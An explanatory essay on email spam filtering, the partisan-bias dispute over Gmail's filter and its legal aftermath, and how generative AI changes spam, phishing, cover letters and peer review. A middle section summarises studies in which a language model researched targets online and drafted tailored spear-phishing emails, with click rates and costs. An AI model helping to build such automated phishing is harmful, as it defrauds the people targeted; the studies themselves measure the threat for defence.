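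Rao and Reiley found that the three largest webmail firms increased their share of the market from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) found a similar shift among organisations with their own domains. In large samples of domains tracked between 2017 and 2021, a handful of outside companies came to handle incoming mail for a larger share, and fewer domains ran their mail in-house. The researchers' own university, UC San Diego, passed its incoming mail through Proofpoint, a company that specialises in filtering.

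Filtering was not the only cause, since free storage, convenience and bundled office software must have helped Google and Microsoft too. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a 2023 document for internet engineers, Mark Nottingham says anti-spam measures are part of the reason running a mail server has become so much more burdensome. He also points to an imbalance of power, because a small server that Gmail rejects may be close to useless, while one that rejects Gmail mostly hurts its own users.

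People who run their own mail servers start at a disadvantage. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* for Outlook.com warn that it may refuse connections from dynamic IP addresses, the changing kind that many home broadband customers have. Authentication doesn't guarantee delivery. In *IP 208.122.213.26 blocked S3150*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Rutger Tolenaar (2026) described a small community platform that Outlook had blocked for eight days, although it sent only a few notifications and passed the SPF, DKIM and DMARC authentication checks.

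When a filter wrongly flags a mail server as a source of spam, everyone who sends mail through that server is affected. According to MXroute (2026), an independent mail host, Microsoft changed its anti-spam system in late February 2026, and messages from mail servers around the world began to be delayed. MXroute said major corporations had the same trouble as small senders.

The Register's report on the episode, quoted in Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules* (2026), included complaints from the administrator of a server for Estonian public libraries and from a mail provider for healthcare workers. One affected company had a clean record in Microsoft's own monitoring tool. ISPreview's *Microsoft Domain Blacklist Causes Email Problems for UK ISP Zen Internet* (2026) reported that customers of the British internet provider Zen had trouble reaching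 Microsoft mailboxes for more than a week in March. Most of these accounts come from the senders, who naturally think their mail is clean, but there are too many accounts to blame on a few badly run servers.

### What recipients gained

Automatic filtering has, on balance, been good for recipients. By 2007 spam was still growing, but most people found it annoying rather than a reason to give up email. A stranger can still write to almost anyone without paying or asking permission. Human screening could not have achieved this at a reasonable cost. A large service such as Hotmail might receive a billion spam messages a day. At five seconds per message, sorting them would have taken about 174,000 people working eight-hour days. Those people would also have been reading users' private mail.

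Email's dependence on automatic filters is easy to overlook until they fail. On 24 January 2026, an overload disrupted Gmail's spam checking for almost five hours. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports that Gmail delivered unchecked messages with a banner warning that it had not scanned them, and left recipients to judge for themselves. Google's engineers added computing capacity and reduced the load, since they had no manual process to fall back on.

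Most users never asked to review what the filters discarded. Providers generally kept a spam folder for doubtful messages, but mail that a server refused outright never reached it. Graham had advised providers to empty the folder quietly and not encourage people to look inside, in case somebody bought something from a spammer. Users may not have asked because they were content, and the filter probably does remove what most of them would have deleted. But their lack of interest is weak evidence about false positives, because people rarely notice when an unexpected message fails to arrive.

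## Who can check or overrule an email filter?

Most senders never learn that a filter blocked them, and those who find out can rarely do much about it. American political campaigns are an exception. They send enough mail to notice when it stops bringing in money, they can afford lawyers, and some of their allies run federal agencies. Republicans have complained for years that Gmail hides their mail from supporters. Few senders are better able to demand an answer, so this dispute is a good test of how far outsiders can check an automatic filter.

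### The 2020 audit

Much of the argument goes back to an experiment reported in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, opened 102 new email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed the accounts up for mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 campaign emails between July and November 2020.

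In the 66 accounts where the mail was left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of the Republican messages to spam and only 8.2% of the Democratic ones. Outlook sent more of the Democratic messages to spam (95.8%) than the Republican ones (75.4%), and so did Yahoo, by 14.2 percentage points. The supposed age, sex and ethnicity of the account holder made no difference.

The researchers used the other 36 accounts to test whether users could correct the filter. In some, they opened every message, which changed almost nothing. In others, they moved all inbox messages to spam, or all spam messages to the inbox, every five days. The table gives the results for Gmail after five rounds.

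| What the Gmail user did | Republican mail sent to spam | Democratic mail sent to spam | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% | 59.4 |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 |
| Moved all spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% | 5.3 |

Each of the last two rows is based on only four accounts, but the changes are large. In Outlook, moving every message out of the spam folder lowered the share sent there by only about 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans.

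A Gmail user can overrule the filter in their own mailbox, but only if they look in the spam folder. Iqbal and colleagues point out that people rarely do. An undecided voter has especially little reason to look there for campaign mail.

A Google spokesperson told Fox News that Gmail adjusts automatically to what users do with their mail, and that political affiliation doesn't affect the filtering. That is a fair objection to treating the 67.6% as a typical Republican supporter's experience, since such a person would presumably have opened some of the mail or moved it out of spam. But it doesn't explain why the filter treated the parties so differently before the user had done anything.

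### What could cause the gap

The researchers could not get both parties to send the same emails, so they matched similar Republican and Democratic messages, using features such as length, number of links and use of capitals, and separately using topics. The gap in Gmail narrowed for some topics but stayed above 40 points, so wording alone seems a poor explanation for it.

But they could not match the campaigns' mailing habits. They left out the sending servers because each party sent over 80% of its mail through four large marketing firms, two of which served both parties. A filter can also judge a campaign by its own domain, the links in its messages and how often other people have complained about it, but only the providers had the complaint records.

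Those habits are the best argument for the filters. Krebs on Security (2025), a site run by the security journalist Brian Krebs, asked anti-spam specialists about WinRed and ActBlue, the main donation platforms for Republicans and Democrats. One of them, Koli-Lõks, runs spam traps, which are email addresses that never signed up for anything. A sender usually reaches one by harvesting addresses from the web or buying a carelessly compiled list. Krebs on Security reported that emails with WinRed links hit the company's traps nearly four times as often as emails with ActBlue links in the last week of July 2025. Another specialist said that hitting traps damages a domain's reputation whether its emails are political or commercial.

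That summer the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory had run something close to the experiment the academics wanted, sending emails that differed only in their donation link. According to the conservative site Townhall, Gmail put the WinRed version in spam with a warning and delivered the ActBlue version to the inbox. If the report is accurate, the link caused the difference. Either a bad reputation for WinRed's domain or political bias against WinRed would produce this result. Either way, a campaign that wrote only to its own subscribers would suffer for what other WinRed customers had done.

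Bad mailing habits can't easily explain all of the audit's results, though. If Republican mail had simply been worse in 2020, Outlook and Yahoo should have treated it worse too. Deliberate bias can't easily explain the results either, since Google would have had to favour one party while Microsoft and Yahoo favoured the other. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the filters may have learned from some voters marking campaign mail as spam and applied what they learned to everyone else's mail. Providers with different users, or filters that weighed complaints differently, could then unintentionally favour opposite parties. The researchers had no reason to believe that the providers meant to influence voters.

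I'd expect the size of any gap to change as campaigns and filters change, and later tests do vary widely.

EmailTooltester, which reviews email software, found after the 2020 election that Gmail sent 10.6% of Republican messages and 4.7% of Democratic ones to spam. Townhall (2026) reported a 90-day test by Inbox.GOP in which 64% of Democratic mail and 46% of Republican mail reached inboxes. These tests measured outcomes from outside the filters and could not show what caused them.

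### Why providers keep the rules secret

If Google published the signals it uses to sort mail into the inbox or the spam folder, spammers could use them to get past the filter without trial and error. The complaint limit is safe to publish, because a sender who keeps complaints low has probably stopped annoying people.

Secrecy is a problem even if every rule is sensible, because a campaign whose mail goes to spam can't tell from the result whether the filter reacted to a spam trap, to users' complaints or to the party's name. Google told Snopes (*Is Gmail ‘Actively Suppressing’ Emails from Republicans?*) that it periodically checks its tools and has repeatedly confirmed that they follow users' behaviour. That may well be true, but nobody outside Google can repeat the check without its data.

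Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, makes the best case for the critics in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*. He argues that a few companies would hold unaccountable power over political communication even if their filters were reacting properly to bad sending practices, so his case doesn't depend on proving bias. Small donations now dominate federal fundraising, he writes, and Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL decide whether the donation links arrive.

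An email provider can hide its filtering rules from spammers and still let an outsider examine them. Google, for example, could let an independent examiner compare complaint records with filter scores in confidence, to check whether two campaigns with similar records were treated similarly. Iqbal and colleagues urged providers to audit their own filters, but warned that reducing a bias might make a filter less effective.

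Even with full access to Google's data, an examiner would have to decide what counts as fair. If one party's mail drew twice as many complaints as the other's, applying the same complaint limit to both would block more of that party's mail. Delivering equal shares of both parties' mail would mean tolerating more complaints about that party's.

### Regulators and the courts

On 26 April 2022, Republican committees filed a complaint based on the audit with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The complaint put the disparity between the shares of Republican and Democratic mail sent to spam at more than 820% for Gmail and about 27% for Outlook. Outlook's disparity is the larger one when the comparison uses the shares that reached the inbox. Democratic messages were 2.8 times as likely as Republican ones to reach a Gmail inbox, while Republican messages were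 nearly six times as likely as Democratic ones to reach an Outlook inbox.

The committees argued that Google had in effect helped the Democrats. Google replied that it filtered spam to give users a better experience and so protect its brand and business, according to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*. The commission dismissed the complaint. A business motive is a good answer to the charge that Google made a gift to a campaign, but a filter run for sound commercial reasons can still treat some senders unfairly.

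In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in a federal court in California. The RNC said Gmail had sent its important end-of-month emails to spam for ten months in a row without explanation (Fortune, 2022). Google denied filtering by party. The RNC later added that the problem stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail, and that the RNC's complaint rate was within the suggested limits according to Google's own data.

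That complaint rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026), the figure Google shows senders covers only authenticated messages that reached the inboxes of engaged users. Suppose Gmail puts 80,000 of a campaign's 100,000 messages in spam, and recipients complain about 40 of the other 20,000. The reported rate could be as low as 0.2%, even if many people who never saw the message would have complained.

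The trial court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* goes through the ruling claim by claim:

- The RNC wanted the court to treat Gmail as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everyone. The judges called this "an imperfect fit" and said the RNC had cited no authority for extending California's carrier rules to email.
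- The claim that Google had negligently interfered with the RNC's fundraising failed because the RNC could not show a special relationship with Google, the economic harm or how Google caused it. The court added that imposing a duty of care could discourage useful spam filtering.
- The RNC could not sue under California's civil rights law because it was not a Gmail user and had not tried to become one.
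- It could not get an injunction under the state's unfair competition law because, by its own account, the problem had stopped in October 2022.

The court could rule on each of these grounds without deciding whether the filter was biased. The ruling also leaves it unclear whether a Gmail user who missed wanted mail would fare better in court than a sender. The law professor Eric Goldman, who writes the blog, thinks the evidence of partisan bias was never credible and that Republican emails may have looked more like spam. The case never reached a trial, which might have tested his view.

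Economic harm is hard to prove. Republican committees estimated in 2022 that they had lost $2 billion. Fox News reported that conservative candidates had raised $737 million through WinRed from Gmail users in 2019 and 2020, alongside the audit's finding that only 32% of Republican mail got through. Scaling up the $737 million in proportion gives about $2.3 billion, or $1.6 billion more than they raised. But this assumes that real donors' filters behaved like those in the untouched test accounts, and that people who never saw a message would have given as much as those who did. Regular donors were the most likely to have opened the mail or moved it out of spam. The 142,000 lost donations in Buzzetti's headline also depend on what people would have given if the mail had arrived.

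On 28 August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned Google's parent company in a letter that partisan email filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice (FTC, 2025). The letter defines an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Google could argue that Gmail users can avoid the injury by retrieving messages from their spam folders, but Ferguson could reply that users must first know the messages are there.

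The letter relied on press reports, public comments and the RNC's lawsuit, and described no testing by the agency. It also cited the distress Google executives showed at a staff meeting after Donald Trump's election in 2016, which is evidence about their politics, not the filter. It warned of a possible investigation but contained no request for data. Google denied the bias claims to Axios that year, according to Townhall.

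### A separate route for campaigns

Political pressure seems to have achieved more than the legal arguments. In 2022, soon after the Republican complaint, Google asked the FEC to approve a pilot programme for campaign mail. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* reported that the commission agreed despite opposition from thousands of commenters, including the Democratic National Committee. Two Democratic commissioners asked whether Google was giving in to Republicans. Google had told the commission that it had commercial reasons for the pilot, such as learning whether the new features improved Gmail.

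Google's Verified Sender Program pilot exempted the bulk mail of participating federal candidates and parties from Gmail's ordinary spam filter. It ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. With the first message, users saw a prompt asking whether they wanted more, and their answers guided how Gmail handled later messages. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) described this as relying less on Gmail's global filters and more on each user's own. The pilot gave the decision back to recipients, but they had to deal with every new campaign themselves.

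The Gmail Verified Sender Program, a version that appears to be permanent, opened on 8 September 2026, the day before a Republican convention in Dallas. It accepts candidates, parties and other political committees that have registered with a federal, state, local or tribal election authority. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from a company that supplies software to Democratic campaigns, says an identity check costs about $100 for two years. A committee must also authenticate its mail and use an internet address that no other sender uses.

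A committee's complaint rate, averaged over 14 days, must stay below 0.3%, the same limit that Google's *Email sender guidelines* set for everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts. One that breaks the rules faces a seven-day suspension or permanent removal.

The benefit members get in return is unclear. Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* describes the programme as a way around the filter, while Cocito says it is not a bypass and doesn't guarantee anyone a place in the inbox. CaptainDNS points out that Google's rules return a suspended committee to "standard" filtering, which implies that members in good standing get something else. Google's documentation doesn't explain what that is, even though the programme grew out of a dispute over secret rules.

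Google says the programme gives campaigns and users long-term clarity. Republican fundraisers welcomed it, but Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was a "VIP lane" that would flood users with unwanted mail. Democrats also send plenty of objectionable mail. The newsletter data4democracy describes Democratic groups that repeatedly extract donations from mostly elderly people and spend much of the money on more fundraising. Letting more campaign mail through would expose more of those people to such appeals.

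Charities cannot join, and neither can advocacy groups organised as social welfare bodies, even if they campaign on the same issues as a committee that can. Gudeman (2026), in *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know*, warned charities that they would now compete with more political appeals for their donors' attention. She advised them to send fewer, better emails and stop writing to people who no longer open them.

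## What does generative AI change for senders and readers?

Email filters had been in use for more than two decades before language models could write fluently. These models reduce the time and money needed to write text and tailor it to each recipient. They also weaken signals that readers relied on because sending them took effort. These changes affect different gatekeepers. A spammer who sends one advertisement to millions of people already spends almost nothing on writing it, so free text saves very little. A fraudster who researches each victim can save half an hour per email. An employer who reads cover letters can lose useful information even if no applicant is trying to cheat.

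### Cheaper text

It is hard to measure how much spam machines write, because nobody can be sure whether a machine wrote any given email. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study in which Barracuda, a company that sells email security, and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago examined unwanted and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. To calibrate their detectors, they assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT came out, and counted any of those emails that a detector labelled as machine-written as a false positive.

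Suppose a detector flags 2% of spam sent before generative AI and 40% of recent spam as AI-written (invented figures). If human spammers' style hasn't changed, false positives can account for at most 2 of those 40 percentage points. So the detector can misclassify many individual emails and still give a usable estimate of how much spam is AI-written.

By April 2025, machines were writing at least 51% of the spam in the sample. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. Both figures are cautious estimates from the most precise of three detectors. The sample contained only malicious emails that Barracuda had caught, so the true shares are higher if machine-written messages get past its filters more often than others do.

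More recent figures are less reliable. Narayanan lists a security vendor's claim, from a 2026 article, that 82% of phishing emails contain AI-generated text, and warns that nobody has independently replicated it. The figure is probably older than the article, because *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on machine-written phishing, cites the same percentage from KnowBe4, another security company, in 2025. Containing AI-generated text is also a looser test than the one Barracuda used.

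This doesn't mean that AI has doubled the amount of spam. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports that attackers mostly use AI to polish their text and have not changed their tactics. Their emails are more formal and contain fewer mistakes, so bad spelling is a less useful warning sign. Attackers also send many rewordings of one message, which makes it harder for providers to spot a campaign by finding the same text in thousands of mailboxes. But large providers reject most spam based on who sent it, which rewording doesn't change. Asaf Cidon, one of the study's leaders, told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that AI spam wasn't a great worry as long as it remained text.

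### Cheaper tailoring

A spear-phishing email is a fraudulent message written for one particular person, and until recently a skilled person had to write it. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (February 2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested how much of this work a program could do. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails, and divided them into four groups. For two groups, a program searched the web for each person, wrote a profile from what it found and drafted an email using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Of the profiles, 88% were accurate and sufficiently detailed.

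In the control group, which received ordinary spam, 12% of people clicked the link in the email. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts and for those the program wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when a person checked the program's work and sometimes corrected it. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Heiding in which AI-only emails had click rates of 30% to 44% and emails written with an expert method had rates of 69% to 79%.

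The apparent tie between the program and the experts is uncertain. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email meant to suit a wide range of researchers, while the program wrote a separate one for each person. And a formatting mistake changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13.

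A much larger test found a smaller effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent fake phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its security training. The employees knew the emails were coming. The researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware, because a criminal might avoid commercial services that keep records.

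| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues' test | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | about 4% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI alone | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate. But they could tailor emails only to employees with public information online, and most of the generic emails went to employees who had none. Among the roughly 600 employees with public information who were sent a generic email, about 5% clicked if a person had written it and 7% if a model had. Compared with those rates, tailoring multiplied the click rate by 1.5 to 2. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each person still did more than twice as well as the program.

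The bigger change is that tailored emails cost less to produce. Each email cost about four cents with Heiding and colleagues' program and less than three cents with Czybik and colleagues'. Doing the same research and writing by hand took Heiding's team 34 minutes per target. Four cents is still more than 1,000 times what a bulk spammer pays to send a message, so a sender has to earn far more from each tailored email to break even.

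It probably can. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136. With a 54% click rate, the average email earns

0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73

The automated email costs about five cents, including a cent for new internet domains to avoid spam filters. The expert's email earns as much as the automated one but takes half an hour to write. At the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, an automated email would still earn 32 cents, over six times its cost. These figures are rough because the 2.35% comes from ordinary online marketing and they assume every email reaches the inbox. The program also took an estimated $16,000 of work to build, and a fraudster would need about 10,000 targets to recover that.

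Language models could also catch these emails, but how well depended on the model. Heiding and colleagues asked two models how suspicious each email looked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from the experiment, while OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged only 15% of them. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still make no mistakes on 18 emails about one time in 20.

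The Braunschweig researchers put their sender on the university's list of approved servers so that every email would arrive. When they separately ran the emails through the university's commercial spam filter, it flagged one of 3,949. The language model was tested on different emails, so the results don't prove that it would have caught the ones the commercial filter missed. Still, they are the best evidence here that tailored fraud could push gatekeepers towards filters that interpret messages. The reasons for such a filter's decisions are harder to check than a blocklist entry.

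An AI filter has to process legitimate emails as well as attacks. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails. If one email in 100 is a tailored attack, screening costs 30 to 90 cents per attack, less than the $1.73 that victims lose per attack under the researchers' assumptions. If only one in 1,000 is an attack, screening costs $3 to $9 per attack, which is more than it saves. These figures use 2024 prices, and cheaper models would make screening worthwhile at lower rates of attack.

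### What fraud reports can count

Fraud losses are growing, as we would expect if AI has made fraud this cheap. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, put Americans' reported losses for 2025 at $20.9 billion, up from $16.6 billion the year before, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that referred to AI. The trade site PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses. Even if all of that fraud happened only because of AI, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase in losses over 2024.

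The true figure could be much higher, because a victim has to notice that AI was involved. Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI total, out of $8.6 billion lost to such scams altogether. For business email compromise, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports just over $30 million involving AI-written emails and cloned voices. That is 1% of the $3 billion lost to this kind of fraud, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Barracuda found AI text in 14% of such emails, so many victims presumably never realised that a machine had written to them. (A share of emails isn't a share of losses, though, and the two samples differ.)

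The figures may also overstate AI's role. Some victims may have mentioned AI because a scammer was selling a fake AI trading scheme, even if the scammer didn't use AI to deceive them. A fraudster who used a chatbot to tidy up an email might have got the money anyway.

The FBI's description of AI fraud extends beyond text to fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). AARP, an American organisation for older people, warns of "family in distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Email filters can't help with phone calls. Phone fraud also used to need a person on the line for every victim, so automation could save phone fraudsters far more labour than it saves spammers.

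### When tailoring stops being informative

A signal that takes effort to send can lose its value even when nobody commits fraud. In April 2023 the jobs site Freelancer.com added a button that wrote a cover letter from the job description. Only workers on its more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job post. They compared this measure with callbacks, meaning private chats that employers started with applicants before choosing one.

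The link between tailoring and callbacks was 52% weaker after the button arrived, according to the paper's November 2026 revision. (The 51% in Narayanan's list comes from an earlier version.) The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

Workers who didn't use the button were affected too. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. An employer who couldn't tell the two apart had good reason to trust all tailored letters less. Some of the workers without the button may have been using ChatGPT, but those who still wrote their own letters gained less from tailoring them.

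Employers gave 22% more weight to the site's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews that newcomers don't have. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs led to interviews, hires or completed work.

The total number of hires could stay the same while different people got the jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated this effect with data from the same site. In its model, more able workers find it easier to write a good application, so they put more effort into it. Employers can therefore infer ability from the application. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before language models were common, then simulated a market in which applications carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

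The simulation goes further than what happened on the site, where tailored letters still had some value. Its estimates of ability are also indirect, based on workers' effort and asking prices. But it gives a reason to doubt that reputation is a good replacement for the letters, because reputation and the other facts visible to employers explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

In the simulation, employers as a group came out less than 1% ahead. They hired weaker workers but paid lower wages, because applicants now had to compete on price. Such employers have little reason to buy an AI judge, since most of the harm falls on good applicants. The signal lost its value even though the number of applications did not surge, which may be because Freelancer.com limits how many jobs a worker can apply for each month.

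### A journal with more to read

Organization Science, a leading management journal, did get a flood of submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied all 6,957 papers first submitted to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and used the scores only to track trends, because no detector is fully reliable on a single text.

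Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI writing account for the whole increase. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, which probably makes the rise look smaller than it was. During the pandemic, submissions had risen by 20%.

The new papers were also harder to read. A standard readability score fell by 1.28 standard deviations in five years, as authors used longer words and more complicated sentences. AI had made spam easier to read by removing mistakes, but this helped less with papers that were already grammatical.

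The editors rejected most of these papers. According to results Carrigan quotes in *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published*, papers with an AI score above 30% were nearly 30 percentage points more likely to be rejected before review. Only 3.2% of those above 70% got an invitation to revise, less than a third of the rate for papers with little AI writing. The editors probably did not recognise the text as machine-written and simply thought the papers were weak.

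That doesn't prove AI made the papers worse. Newcomers to the field used it more than other authors did, and so did researchers at universities that had responded strongly to a ranking based on publication counts. Without AI, some of these papers would still have been weak and others might never have been written, but editors had to deal with weak papers in either case.

Human judgment held up at this journal, though it required much more reading. "But the humans are getting tired," Gartenberg and colleagues write. The journal's reviewers have started using AI too. More than 30% of reviews now show some sign of it, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, and those reviews focus more on theory and less on data.

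Other parts of science have seen larger increases. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, nearly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv responded by limiting how many papers each person can submit.

### Can people still tell by reading?

Ordinary readers are bad at recognising machine-written text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. Participants did little better than chance at guessing which ones a machine had written, even though the models were older than ChatGPT. They tended to trust profiles that used "I", contractions or stories about family, all of which a model can easily produce.

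People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognizing machine-written text than people who rarely use them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by people or machines. Frequent users were very accurate without training, and the majority verdict of five of them was wrong about only one article. Readers who rarely used the models did about as well as chance.

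An experienced editor such as Clarke may therefore be right to trust his own judgment. But such judgment works best on a whole article, and a two-line payment request offers far fewer clues. It also takes time, which overwhelmed gatekeepers lack. Most magazines could not assign five careful readers to each submission.

Recognising a machine's style also does little to stop fraud, since plenty of honest people use the same tools. Participants in Heiding and colleagues' experiment who were suspicious of an email most often gave the sender as the reason. About 40% of those who received AI-tailored emails said the personal details had made them trust the message more. The Organization Science editors could reject weak papers without knowing who or what had written them.

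### Honest senders

Many honest senders have good reasons to use AI, especially if they write poorly or in a second language. When Freelancer.com introduced an AI writing tool, letters improved most for the workers who had tailored theirs least before. Workers with access to the tool were about 5% more likely to get a callback, but Cui and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because it depends on how the two groups would have fared without the tool. They also cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which jobseekers who got help with spelling and grammar were hired more often, and their employers were no less satisfied.

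The evidence from Organization Science is less encouraging. Research teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language used AI more than others did, but it did not improve their chances and may have hurt them. The amount of help seems to matter, since papers with AI scores between 15% and 30%, which Gartenberg and colleagues regard as collaboration between author and machine, did slightly better than those with lower scores. Authors who use AI to correct their English still have to supply the argument. Having it draft the paper may add the long words and jargon that put the editors off.

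Workers on Freelancer.com sent over three-quarters of their AI-written cover letters within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher; the average chance was 0.44%. Part of that difference may be because workers took more trouble over the jobs that suited them best.

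## Which institutions now let AI do the judging, and why?

The editors of Organization Science received more papers, many of them weaker, and kept reading them. Other institutions have handed some of the judging to software. Dates are a useful first test of whether machine-generated material caused that change, because generative AI cannot be the original reason for a filter that was in use before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

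| Setting | What rose | What the filter decides | Can a person reverse it? | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Papers submitted to conferences | Usually nothing by itself, but one conference rejected papers on a detector's score | Usually | The flood |
| Hiring | Applications per job | Which applicants a recruiter sees first | Yes, if the recruiter looks further down the list | The filter |
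| Platform moderation | Posts, long before machines could write them | Whether a post stays up | Often, after a complaint | The filter |
| Payments and claims | Fraud, now with forged documents and cloned voices | Whether a payment goes through or a claim gets extra checks | Usually, once the customer calls | The filter |
| Public comments | Form letters and comments in other people's names | Which comments are copies of each other | Yes | A flood, but an older one |

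### A conference with an official AI reviewer

Peer review, in which specialists assess a paper before publication, has the best evidence that a surge in submissions came before the use of AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). It responded mainly by recruiting more people to the committee that reviews papers and supervises the reviewers. The committee roughly tripled, to 28,000 people, so it grew faster than the number of submissions, though its members were probably less experienced on average.

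Recruiting may not work for long. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the condition that reviewers can read everything properly only if

number of submissions × time needed for each ≤ total reviewing time available

If the left side grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. If AAAI's submissions kept doubling every year, tripling the committee once would offset about 19 months of growth. Naito assumes that reviewing capacity grows slowly, which is less true of conferences than of courts or patent offices, because a new paper usually comes with authors who can review other papers. But the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and it expects much higher numbers for 2027.

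AAAI also added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the system around an OpenAI model and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined each paper in five stages, covering the argument, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the results and their significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Another program checked the reviews for problems, such as revealing who wrote the paper, and a person inspected what it found. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

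AAAI let AI judge papers but gave it very little power. Each AI review was labeled and contained no score or recommendation. Every paper still got at least two human reviews, and AAAI promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) that only people would make the decisions.

Leaving out the scores was probably wise. Verma's team asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted almost everything, and the other two, including GPT-5, which AAAI used, accepted about two-thirds. The models had only the conference's reviewing guidelines and no target for how many papers to accept, so the result doesn't measure AAAI's more elaborate system. But it suggests that a model can write sensible comments on a paper without being able to judge whether the paper is good enough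 to accept.

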